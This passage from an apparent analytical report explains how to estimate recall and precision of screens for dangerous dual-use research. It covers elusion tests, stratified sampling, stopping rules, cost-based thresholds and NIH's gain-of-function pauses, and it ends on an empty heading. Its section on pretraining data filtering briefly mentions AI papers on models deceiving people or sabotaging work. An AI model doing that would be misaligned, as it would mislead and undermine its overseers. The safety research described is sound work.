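Only the positives count towards n. The Georgetown team's recall of 0.80 came from 200 documents, but the appendix doesn't give the number of positives. If there were 40, the interval is at least as wide as in the second row, and possibly wider because the team drew a stratified sample, in which some documents may have represented many more papers than others.

### Sampling the unflagged papers

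Lawyers have the same problem when a party to a lawsuit must hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software selects the documents that look relevant, and people read a random sample of the rest. The share of unselected documents that are relevant is called elusion, and reading the sample to estimate it is called an elusion test.

Let N₁ be the number of flagged papers and N₀ the number of unflagged ones. Reviewers read n₁ and n₀ papers from the two groups and find r₁ and r₀ positives. The estimated recall is:

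recall = (N₁ × r₁/n₁) / (N₁ × r₁/n₁ + N₀ × r₀/n₀)

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, shows that recall estimates from small samples can be badly wrong. In his example, the software retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. If reviewers read a sample of 100 documents from each group, the estimate averages 31% over many repetitions. In about one repetition in 20, the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, so estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that people who test their own system therefore have a reason to keep the sample small, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a relevant document that the software missed.

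If a sample contains no positives, reviewers should therefore report an upper limit on the share of positives, again roughly 3 divided by the number of papers read, rather than an estimate of zero. In the earlier two-stage example, the screen flagged 1,085 of a million papers and found about 85 of the 100 positives. Reviewers who read 10,000 of the unflagged papers would have an 86% chance of finding no positives. They could then conclude only that the screen missed at most about 300 positives, so its recall was above 22%. To show that recall was at least 80%, they would have to read roughly 130,000 unflagged papers and find no positives. This would take six years and probably fail, because a sample of that size would contain about two of the 15 missed papers.

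The bioRxiv screen by Sharma and colleagues is small enough for an elusion test of its first stage, a string filter that excluded 50,352 preprints. If specialists read 500 of these at random and found no positives, the upper limit on the share of positives among the excluded preprints would be 0.6%, or about 300 missed preprints. The language model flagged 11.4% of the scored preprints on a DURC criterion. At that rate, it would flag about 270 of the 2,361 preprints that the filter kept. Even if all 270 were true positives, the filter's recall could be as low as 47%. To show that the filter had missed no more than 30, specialists would need to read about 5,000 excluded preprints and find no positives.

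The team drew 500 of the excluded preprints as a control, but a model scored them and no specialist read them. The team published an average score of 0.020 over 17 criteria, but not the number of preprints flagged. That average implies a total of about 170 points, and a preprint is flagged if it scores at least three points on any one criterion, so anywhere from 0 to 56 preprints could have been flagged. A low score from the model also doesn't prove that a preprint is harmless, so the sample may have contained positives either way.

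Even when a sample contains a few positives, the interval depends on how it is calculated. The standard method at the time of Webber's study assumed that errors in estimated recall follow a symmetrical bell curve. In simulations of legal searches, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The method also gave an upper limit of 107% for one team's recall in a 2009 test at the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of public trials of search software.

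Webber recommends a different method. It uses the sample to calculate how probable each possible number of positives is in the flagged group and in the unflagged group. A computer then draws one number from each distribution, calculates recall from the pair, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In the same simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, but they were 28 percentage points wide on average. Webber also found that devoting about 80% of the reading to the unflagged group made the interval nearly as narrow as possible, but made the estimate of precision worse.

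### Reading more of the high-scoring papers

The unflagged papers are not all equally likely to be positives. One that scored just below the threshold is a better candidate than one that scored near zero, so reviewers can find more missed positives by dividing the papers into score bands and reading a larger share of the higher ones. This is stratified sampling. To estimate the total, they multiply the share of positives in each band's sample by the size of the band and add up the results. Here is an invented example with 100,000 papers and a threshold of 0.5:

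| Score | Papers | Read | Positives found | Estimated positives in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (flagged) | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 4,000 | 400 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 15,000 | 500 | 1 | 30 |
| Below 0.05 | 80,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 300 / 410, or 73%. Reviewers who counted papers without weighting them would get 60 / 69, or 87%. The 1,600 papers included 69 positives, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would have contained about seven.

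The design has a weak point in the bottom band. Even with no positives among the 500 papers sampled, there could be up to 480 among the band's 80,000, which would put recall at about 34%. Stratification works well when the positives a classifier misses score just below the cutoff, but it is poor at detecting those that score close to zero, such as papers on an organism that was absent from the training data. The single positive in the third band also stands for 30 papers, so if its label is wrong, the recall estimate is off by several percentage points.

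### Known positives and overlapping screens

Another method takes much less work because no one has to read any harmless papers: collect papers already known to be positives and count how many the screen flags. But known positives are rarely typical. People tend to know about a dangerous paper because it caused a controversy or used the expected vocabulary, and those same features make it easy for software to find.

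Suppose a screen finds 95% of conspicuous positives and 40% of obscure ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its true recall is 67.5%, but it would score 89.5% on a list in which nine out of ten papers are conspicuous. A list can also understate recall if it includes papers that are not true positives, as with the gene-transfer papers that Godbold and colleagues had collected. A list gives a fairer test if its compilers did not use the same features as the screen. For example, a list compiled from citations or specialists' recommendations tests a word-based classifier better than one compiled by keyword search.

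Two screens can also test each other. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If screen A finds a positives, screen B finds b, and m of these are the same papers, then:

total positives = a × b / m

Suppose reviewers confirm 60 positives from A and 50 from B, with 40 in common. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. A's estimated recall is 40 / 50, or 80%, the share of B's confirmed positives that A also found.

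This capture-recapture method assumes that a paper missed by A is no more likely than any other to be missed by B. Two classifiers that read the same abstracts will usually violate this assumption. Suppose there are 100 positives, half of them plain and half obscure, and each screen finds 90% of the plain ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each finds 55, and they share 42 or 43. The formula then gives a total of 71 positives and a recall of 77%, although the true recall is 55%. When two screens tend to miss the same papers, the method overestimates recall, so its result is best read as an upper limit.

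### When reviewers can stop reading

In systematic reviews, people often read papers in order of score, updating the ranking as they go, and they need a rule for when to stop. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that reviewers who stop early should be able to give a target recall and their confidence of having reached it, since they can't know the true recall until they have read everything.

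*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a rule for deciding when to stop screening. It assumes that recall is below the target and lets reviewers stop only when their results would be sufficiently unlikely if that were true. The calculation is simplest when a random sample of the remaining papers contains no positives. If at least k positives must remain whenever recall is below the target, and reviewers read a fraction f of the remaining papers, the chance of missing all k is about (1 − f)^k. They can stop when this is below 5%.

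Suppose screeners have found 95 positives and want a recall of 95%. Falling short would mean that at least six positives remain, so they have to read 39% of the remaining papers without finding one. If they have found only 19 positives, falling short would mean that at least two remain, and they have to read 78%. These percentages don't depend on how many papers remain. For a screen that finds only a few dozen positives in a million papers, proving 95% recall means reading most of the literature. A lower target is more realistic. With 19 positives found and a target of 70%, falling short would mean that at least nine remain, so reading 28% of the remaining papers would be enough, though that is still about 280,000 papers out of a million.

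Simpler stopping rules require less reading but give less assurance. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* describes several, including extrapolating from an initial random sample, fitting a curve to the number of relevant papers found so far, and stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant papers in a row. The last is a poor fit for dual-use screening. If one in 500 of the remaining papers is a positive, there is still a 67% chance that the next 200 papers will all be harmless.

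*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded studies without a person reading them. The reviewers did not specify their stopping rule in 57 of these, and they discussed the biases or limitations of excluding studies this way in only seven of the 96.

A target recall is not always what the user needs. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, point out that the idea comes from legal disclosure, where a party may have to prove how much it has handed over. A patent examiner, by contrast, needs only one earlier document that describes the invention. They propose that reviewers continue only while:

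chance that the next paper is relevant × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

The middle term is the average amount by which certainty would improve the final decision. If certainty is worth £10,000 and a paper costs £5 to read, reviewers should continue while the next paper has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being relevant. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, rules of this type generally balanced benefits and costs better than recall targets did, at the prices the researchers assumed.

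In dual-use screening, an analyst could likewise stop at the first clear case if they only want to know whether anyone has published a certain kind of experiment, but they still need recall to know how much of this work exists. The rule also requires putting a value on the harm from overlooking a dangerous paper, which is far harder than estimating the cost of a patent dispute.

### Disputed and mistaken labels

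All these methods treat the reader's label as the truth. Since specialists disagree about which research is dangerous, a study should report how often its readers agreed, but the raw percentage is misleading when positives are rare. Suppose two readers label 1,000 papers. Both call 10 dangerous, they split on 20, and both call the other 970 harmless. They agree on 98% of all the papers, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them called dangerous.

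Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Here the readers disagree on 2% of papers. Shuffling all their labels at random among the papers would raise disagreement to about 3.9%, so alpha is about 0.49. The usual minimum is 0.67, and Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions.

Labels can have a high alpha and still be wrong, whether people or software assigned them. A fixed word list run three times on the same abstracts would have an alpha of 1 even if every flag were wrong. Checking whether a model is right requires labels from people who have read the papers, preferably without seeing the model's scores.

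Readers also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can ruin an elusion test when positives are this rare, because the test then mostly measures the readers' false-positive rate. For the screen that found 85 of 100 positives in a million papers, a sample of 10,000 unflagged papers probably contains no positives at all. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless paper in 1,000 as dangerous, they report about 10 missed positives in that sample. Scaled up to all the unflagged papers, that becomes about 1,000, and estimated recall is 8% when true recall is 85%.

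The remedy takes little work here, because a second specialist needs to check only the 10 papers labelled dangerous. But that check would not find dangerous papers labelled harmless. A tired reader who has seen thousands of harmless abstracts may overlook a dangerous one, which makes recall look too high. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* names both screening fatigue and over-inclusiveness as likely sources of error in human labels. Organisers can measure the effect of fatigue by mixing known positives into the pile and counting how many the readers catch. Mixing flagged and unflagged papers also prevents readers from guessing which label the screen gave.

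### From a flagged share to a base rate

The formula used earlier for journals' flag counts, π = (q − f) / (r − f), estimates the base rate (π) from the share of papers that a screen flags (q), the screen's recall (r) and its false-positive rate (f). Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

A large screen for paper-mill papers, which businesses fabricate and sell to researchers, shows how much the correction can matter. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a BERT model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers, or 9.87%.

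The researchers tested the model on two sets of labelled papers. The internal set came from the same sources as the training data, and the external set used suspected paper-mill papers that image-integrity experts had listed. The last two columns apply the correction to the published counts:

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Corrected base rate | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
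| Internal | 239 / 276 (87%) | 12 / 275 (4.4%) | 6.7% | 59% |
| External | 2,698 / 3,094 (87%) | 27 / 3,100 (0.9%) | 10.4% | 92% |

Recall is the same in both sets, so nearly all of the difference comes from the false-positive rate. The estimated number of paper-mill papers in the literature is about 177,000 with the internal figures and about 276,000 with the external figures. Scancar and colleagues estimate a precision of roughly 0.7, assuming that 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills. That precision matches the internal error rates, but with those rates and a 10% base rate, the model would have flagged 12.6% of the literature, and it flagged only 9.87%.

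The published 95% interval for the flagged share, 9.83% to 9.90%, is narrow because the model screened millions of papers, but it covers only random variation in that share. The 12 errors among 275 controls are compatible with a false-positive rate from 2.5% to 7.5%. As the false-positive rate rises across that range, the corrected base rate falls from about 8.7% to 3.0%.

The intervals do not cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of controls. To avoid including undetected fakes, the researchers took their controls mainly from leading journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese research. Ordinary genuine papers may resemble paper-mill output more closely than these do, and so be flagged more often. But the model flagged only 2% of papers from the United States and about 1% of papers from the early 2000s. Correcting either figure with the internal false-positive rate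 of 4.4% would give a negative base rate, which is impossible. The false-positive rate must therefore vary between parts of the literature, so a single correction for all of it cannot be accurate.

The gap matters most for China, whose institutions account for 68% of the flags. The training and internal test data included only 101 genuine papers from Chinese institutions, all from four elite journals. The estimated share of Chinese cancer papers that come from paper mills is about 40% if the model wrongly flags 1% of ordinary genuine papers from China, and about 24% if it wrongly flags 20%.

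Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that only 39 controls were false positives and that 90% of the paper-mill papers the model missed had first authors in China, which they read as a sign that it does not over-flag Chinese work. The second figure is weak evidence, because about the same share of all the paper-mill papers was Chinese. Chinese papers made up 47% of the combined test sets and few of the controls were Chinese, so roughly 90% of the paper-mill papers must have been. Testing for over-flagging would require a random sample of ordinary Chinese papers that experts had checked.

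When positives are very rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate makes the correction useless. Suppose the base rate is 0.01%, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The screen flags 1.009% of papers, nearly all of them harmless. If its developers estimate the false-positive rate at 0.99%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.021%, twice the true value. If they estimate it at 1.01%, the formula gives a base rate slightly below zero. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly four million labelled harmless papers.

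It is better in that case to read the flagged papers and measure precision directly:

total positives = flagged papers × precision / recall

Out of a million papers, this screen flags about 10,090, which specialists could read in about 840 hours. They would find 90 positives, and dividing 90 by the recall of 0.90 gives the correct total of 100. If they knew only that recall was between 0.65 and 0.90, their estimate of the total would range from 100 to 138.

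## Choosing the threshold for journals, funders and training data

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged paper. Users can accept many false alarms for each dangerous paper they find if a specialist only spends five minutes on each flag, but far fewer if a flag stops a publication or a grant.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let p be the probability that a paper is a positive, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless paper, and C_FN the cost of failing to flag a positive. Flagging the paper has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the paper is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

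p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a second reading costs $10 of a specialist's time and a missed positive costs $100,000. The threshold is then 10 / 100,010, so any paper with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous is worth a second reading. If a flag instead blocks publication, and blocking a harmless paper wastes $50,000 of work, the threshold rises to 50,000 / 150,000, or one in three. A paper with a 2% chance of being dangerous should therefore get a second reading but should not be blocked because of its score alone. These figures are invented, and each threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

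C_FN is usually smaller than the full harm a dangerous paper could do, because a flag does not always prevent that harm. If the specialist recognises 70% of the positives, and refusing a paper prevents its misuse half the time, a flag avoids only 35% of the expected harm.

The rule applies to the last papers a lower threshold would add, not to the average flagged paper. For the first section's example of 1,000 papers, it gives these break-even points:

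| Change of threshold | Positives gained | False alarms added | Worth it if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing to high | 8 | 2 | 0.25 false alarms |
| High to middle | 7 | 33 | 4.7 false alarms |
| Middle to low | 4 | 146 | 36.5 false alarms |
| Low to flag everything | 1 | 799 | 799 false alarms |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low flags another 150 papers, of which only 2.7% are positives. Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore stop at the middle threshold, even though the overall precision at the low threshold, 9.5%, might look acceptable.

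The rule also requires real probabilities, not raw scores. Suppose half of the training papers were positives, the base rate in the literature is 0.01%, and the rule is to read any paper with a probability above 0.1%. After correction for the base rate, a raw score of about 0.91 corresponds to a probability of 0.1%. A user who set the raw threshold at 0.001 instead would probably flag most of the literature.

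### When reviewer hours set the limit

Many organisations can't choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missed papers against that of false alarms, because they have a fixed number of reviewers. They rank the papers by score and read from the top until they run out of time, so the scores don't need to be accurate probabilities.

The costs still help decide how many hours to pay for. The earlier example of stratified sampling had 100,000 papers and an estimated 410 positives. At five minutes per paper, the highest score band takes 83 hours to read and contains 300 positives, which is about 17 minutes per positive. The next band takes 333 hours and contains 80, or just over four hours each. The band below that takes 1,250 hours and contains 30, or about 42 hours each. An organisation that stops after the first band is acting as if finding another dangerous paper were worth less than four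 hours of a specialist's time. Few would defend that valuation as a judgement about harm, but a staffing budget can easily lead to it.

When reviewers' hours are fixed, recall can also fall without anyone choosing to lower it. If the literature grows by half and the team does not, the reviewers read a smaller share of the ranked papers each year. They still read the same number of papers, so their own records may not reveal the drop.

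### Fixing recall first at the National Library of Medicine

Another approach is to decide how many positives the screen may miss, set the threshold to match, and have people remove the false alarms. The National Library of Medicine tested this on a harmless task. Indexers assign terms to every article in most MEDLINE journals, but about 200 journals, mainly in general science and chemistry, also publish work outside biomedicine, so indexers had to pick out the relevant articles. Between 2000 and 2017, the number of articles from these journals grew from about 13,000 to 78,000 a year, while the share that indexers selected fell from about 90% to 25%.

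In *A High Recall Classifier for Selecting Articles for MEDLINE Indexing*, Rae, Savery and colleagues combined four traditional classifiers based on TF-IDF with a neural network that also used the journal and the year. After talking to the indexers, they aimed for a recall of about 99.5%. They chose the threshold on one set of articles from 2018 and tested it on another 29,833. Recall was 99.4% and precision was 38.0%. The classifier could discard 54% of the articles, which would spare the indexers about 40,000 articles a year.

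The best model depended on the threshold. The neural network alone did better at moderate recall, but the combination was usually more precise at very high recall. A developer who compared the models by overall performance might have chosen the wrong one for this job.

The result does not carry over easily to dangerous papers, because 18% of the test articles were relevant and dangerous papers are much rarer. Based on the published figures, the classifier wrongly kept about 36% of the irrelevant articles. It is still well worth using for indexers who would otherwise read everything. But if 0.01% of papers were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, reviewers would have to read more than a third of the literature, and only about one in 3,600 of the papers they read would be dangerous.

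The Library also had 1.5 million past decisions to learn from, and the indexers could tolerate some misses. At 80,000 articles a year, a recall of 99.4% means missing roughly 90 relevant ones. Rae and colleagues considered this acceptable for the time saved, and noted that human indexers also miss articles and disagree about what is relevant. Missing one dangerous paper could matter much more than leaving a database slightly less complete.

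Even in this task, the target class changed over time. Indexers had selected 64% of the articles in the training data, which came from earlier years, but a smaller share of recent ones. The researchers thought stricter selection rules were the most likely reason. They gave the neural network the publication and indexing years so that it could adjust. A dual-use screen would have far fewer labelled papers for learning a new definition.

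### Journals and preprint servers

Preprint servers already have people look briefly at every submission. According to its website, bioRxiv does a basic check for plagiarism, offensive or non-scientific content, and material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. medRxiv, its sister server for medicine, also checks for material that could endanger patients or the public, such as dual-use research. On both servers, staff check the manuscript first and outside specialists then look at it, but neither step is peer review. arXiv relies on volunteer moderators who are subject experts, with some help from software, but they mainly check whether a paper is scholarly and in the right category.

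Software could support these checks without adding much work. If it flagged preprints at the same rate as Sharma and colleagues' language model, a server like bioRxiv would get about 270 flags a year, or five a week. A specialist could spend an hour on each, which is far more than the current check allows. The specialist would not see the preprints that the first-stage filter rejects, but the existing human check would cover those.

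Refusing a paper requires a different threshold from milder responses, such as asking for changes. A false alarm can delay publication by months, and the benefit of refusal is uncertain because the authors can post the paper elsewhere. Journals seem to set a high threshold for refusal, since they have flagged few manuscripts and rarely rejected one.

### The NIH search for dangerous gain-of-function projects

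In the largest recent search by a funder, a list made for review became a list for suspension. Two days after the executive order of May 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* told everyone with NIH funding to search their own projects for possible dangerous gain-of-function research. On 18 June, NIH (2025) gave them until 30 June to finish, extended the search to unfunded collaborations, and said it would accept no requests for exceptions.

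NIH searched its own portfolio at the same time. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked its infectious-disease institute, NIAID, to identify projects that could meet the definition. NIAID's staff made a list, then removed the projects they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to come later.

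The published counts come mostly from press reports, which Treatment Action Group (2025), an organisation that campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, collected in July:

| Group of awards | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspended | More than 40 |
| Suspended awards on tuberculosis, by the group's own count | At least 22 |
| Additional awards flagged for possible suspension | 172 |
| Tuberculosis studies on the list that NIH reviewers had judged safe | Nearly a dozen |

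NIH had therefore flagged more than 210 awards and suspended roughly a fifth of them by that point. If all the studies its reviewers had judged safe were among those suspended, the reviewers regarded about a quarter of the suspensions as false alarms. The precision of the whole list is unknown because NIH has not published a final decision on each project.

Scientists objected mainly to the breadth of the search. Treatment Action Group reported that 12 of the suspended tuberculosis awards were listed because of the criterion on treatment resistance. It argued that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades immunity, and that some were meant to weaken it. Godbold and colleagues had the same difficulty with published papers, where most of the work on drug resistance looked harmless on closer reading. In a letter on behalf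 of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) added that NIH had stopped experiments that had been standard in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years. Treatment Action Group also signed that letter, so the two assessments are not independent.

NIH argued in its defence that a pause is not a final judgement. If a pause lasts a few weeks, its effect is closer to that of a second reading than a cancelled grant, and a low threshold is reasonable. But NIH still had these projects paused in July 2026, a year later. By then staff may have left and experiments may have lapsed, so a false alarm did more harm than it had at first, yet the threshold had not changed. NIAID's shorter list would have caused less disruption, but it might have missed projects that the reviewers had misjudged. A funder could avoid much of this dilemma by reviewing the full list quickly and suspending only the projects that still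 looked dangerous.

The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to assess all their proposed and ongoing life-science research, not just the projects they already consider risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). This should find some overlooked cases, but it lowers the base rate among the projects assessed, so a larger share of the flags will be wrong unless the criteria become more exact.

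### Filtering text before training a model

Developers of large language models also use screens, to give their models less opportunity to learn dangerous material. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns facts from a huge collection of text. Before this stage starts, a filter scores each document and removes those above a threshold.

A false alarm does much less harm in screening training data than it does at a journal or funder. Nobody loses a grant or a publication, and the developer can usually replace a deleted document with another. This favours a low threshold, although removing too much biology could make a model worse at ordinary science.

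*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on filtered and unfiltered text. The main collection had about 410 million documents, and a smaller one for the final stage of training had about 89 million. The first filter used a list of 6,178 terms, selected from those a language model had extracted from more than 15,000 papers on dual-use biology. It caught any document containing at least two of the terms. For some of the models, a fine-tuned classifier then checked these documents and restored those that seemed harmless.

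The word list had a recall of 98% on labelled documents. Its precision was 58% on a test set made from existing collections of scientific papers and other texts, and 44% after the researchers added web documents labelled by a language model. Positives were far more common in both sets than in ordinary web text. The word list alone removed 8.42% of the main collection. Adding the classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, reduced this to 0.94%. If that 0.94% contained exactly the documents that should have been removed, the word list's precision on web text was about 11%.

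The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the final-stage documents. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would be right for someone who considered a miss about 94 times as bad as a false alarm.

To measure the effect, they used multiple-choice questions on biology that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The scores here are averages over two versions of this test, on which guessing gives about 25%, and over four general tests:

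| Filter | Main collection removed | Final-stage documents removed | Dual-use biology score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages | 8.4% | 9.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 30.4% | 57.9% |

Either filter removed roughly two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Adding the classifier nearly halved the number of final-stage documents removed and changed the dual-use score by only half a percentage point, so in this experiment the second step kept a good deal of harmless text with little loss of safety. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, far more than models with safeguards added after training.

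However, the filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, though a person with the same search tool could find it too.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic looked for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and tested several classifiers on these. Prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the best F1, 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94, and the team used it because running the large one on the whole collection would have cost too much.

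The study does not report precision and recall separately, or the share of data removed. If half of the test documents were harmful and the small model's precision and recall were both 0.94, its false-positive rate was 6%. In a collection where 1% of documents are harmful, its precision would be about 14%.

At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered the trained model's accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell by a third. Tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose showed no significant loss. The effect looks weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams used different models, data and questions, so the comparison doesn't show which filter was better.

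A second classifier did not always help. When Chen and colleagues had the large prompted model check the small model's flags, the resulting filter slightly raised the weapons score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real documents differed from the artificial ones in the test. A high F1 on artificial text was evidently a poor predictor of the filter's effect in training.

They also suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe how models could deceive people or sabotage their work. This may not be effective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

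A newer approach removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the researchers labelled tokens by weak supervision, using a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, which worked better than their supervised methods. They then trained small classifiers that take a small fraction of pretraining compute to run. Poor labels made filtering less effective, but lowering the threshold made up for much of this when the model had enough pretraining. A developer with a mediocre classifier can therefore accept lower precision in return for recall, which is much less attractive to a funder. The researchers also warn that models which learn efficiently might pick up a capability from only a few mislabelled examples, so missed documents may matter more in future.

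### A narrow band of pathogen data

In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a small class of biological data and leave most of it open. They came from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities, and more than 100 researchers endorsed the plan, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Their main concern is data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because specialised AI models trained on such data might help someone design a dangerous virus. Governments would review the restrictions regularly.

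Legitimate researchers could still get the restricted data, but not anonymously. A false alarm would then do less harm, because a harmless dataset on the restricted list would be less convenient to use but still available. O'Brien and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for models that users can reach only through a company's servers. The company could train the model on filtered text, then let trusted users connect it to a database of the dual-use material.

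The plan would also rely much less on a classifier because, like the old lists of agents, it uses criteria that are easy to check. But recall would be lower if a danger came from data outside the list. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. This unpredictability is a reason to act early, but it also makes it harder to know which data belong in the narrow band.

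### The case for wide nets and the case for narrow ones

People who favour wide screening point out that nobody can withdraw a dangerous result once it is public, because copies spread and a later restriction affects only those who obey it. A false alarm is usually reversible, since a journal can publish a delayed paper next month. If a miss could contribute to a pandemic, they argue, C_FN is enormous and the threshold should be very low.

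Critics can reply that this reasoning justifies almost anything. In the earlier example, raising the cost of a miss from $100,000 to $10 million lowers the threshold for blocking a paper from one in three to about one in 200. At that threshold, a journal should be willing to block 200 harmless papers to stop one dangerous one. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of a miss, so two people who agree on a classifier's error rates can still disagree about the threshold by a factor of 100. Irreversibility also matters much less for a paper that has been public for 10 years. Flagging it will not undo the publication, though it may help with counting risky research or filtering training data.

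People also disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and Treatment Action Group argues that stopping research on it does more harm than the suspended projects could. The benefits of the most dangerous kind of research are less clear. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found broad agreement that enhancing pathogens with pandemic potential carries risks, but not on how far this work had directly led to vaccines or treatments. Blocking a truly dangerous project might therefore lose less than its defenders claim, but this doesn't reduce the harm of blocking an ordinary study that a screen has mistaken for one.

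Broad screening can also discourage researchers whose work it never stops. The ASM letter warned that the suspensions could drive researchers out of whole fields. Institutions have reason to be cautious because penalties under the 2026 policy include loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible legal action for false statements. A university bears much of the burden of missing a dangerous project, while the scientist bears much of the burden of a false alarm, so the university has reason to set a lower threshold than the cost rule would give for society as a whole. Defenders of broad screening can answer that confidential review and quick decisions would reduce the deterrent effect, though both depend on having enough reviewers.

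When a screen flags many items, reviewers' time runs out first. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism,'* describes another NIH review, in which a tool flagged phrases about health equity in grants. Staff found the work slow and tedious, and one employee knew of a colleague who had spent hours on it with a single investigator. A flagged pathogen project could easily take as long, and the five minutes per abstract assumed so far would cover only the first look.

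Tired reviewers can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose a wide screen flags 95% of positives but sends reviewers so many papers that they recognise only 70% of the flagged positives. The screen and reviewers together find 66.5% of all positives. A narrower screen that flags 80%, with reviewers who recognise 90% of those, finds 72%. An organisation could use the fatigue test described earlier, which mixes known positives into the pile, to see which case it is closer to.

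The list of flagged papers is sensitive because it could guide someone looking for dangerous methods. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents that their filter removed. A list on which one paper in 3,000 is dangerous saves such a reader little effort, but the risk grows with precision, and a list that specialists have checked could save a great deal. Supporters of wide screening therefore have reason to guard the reviewed list much more closely than the raw flags.

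Keeping the list of flagged papers secret also prevents outsiders from finding errors in it. GAO found that the US health department does not always publish key information about how it reviews risky pathogen research, and recommended that it share more. Some of the department's officials supported releasing general information. A screening organisation could publish its criteria, the number of papers it flagged and the error rates it measured, and show the titles only to vetted auditors. It would also need to tell authors when their own paper is flagged and give them a way to contest the flag, neither of which requires a public list.

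## How a screen for dangerous AI capability research would be tested

Two searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no classifier that screens AI papers for dangerous capabilities. A company or government may have built one without publishing it, or described one only on a website. The precision and recall of such a screen are therefore unknown, but classifiers for related tasks give some idea of what to expect.

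The closest study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, based on titles and abstracts. A second stage confirmed 2,182 safety papers and gave each a main subject. Evaluating dangerous capabilities was the main subject of only 11, or about one in 6,300 of all the papers sorted.

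Those 11 papers evaluate dangerous capabilities, which means measuring what a model can do, so they would not count as positives for a danger screen, which looks for work that would make models more capable. Most work of that kind has no safety focus, so the first stage would classify it as general machine learning and drop it. That suited Silva and Oduro, who wanted to know how safety research treats racial harm, but a safety classifier reused as a danger screen would miss much of the work it needs to find.

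### Candidate definitions

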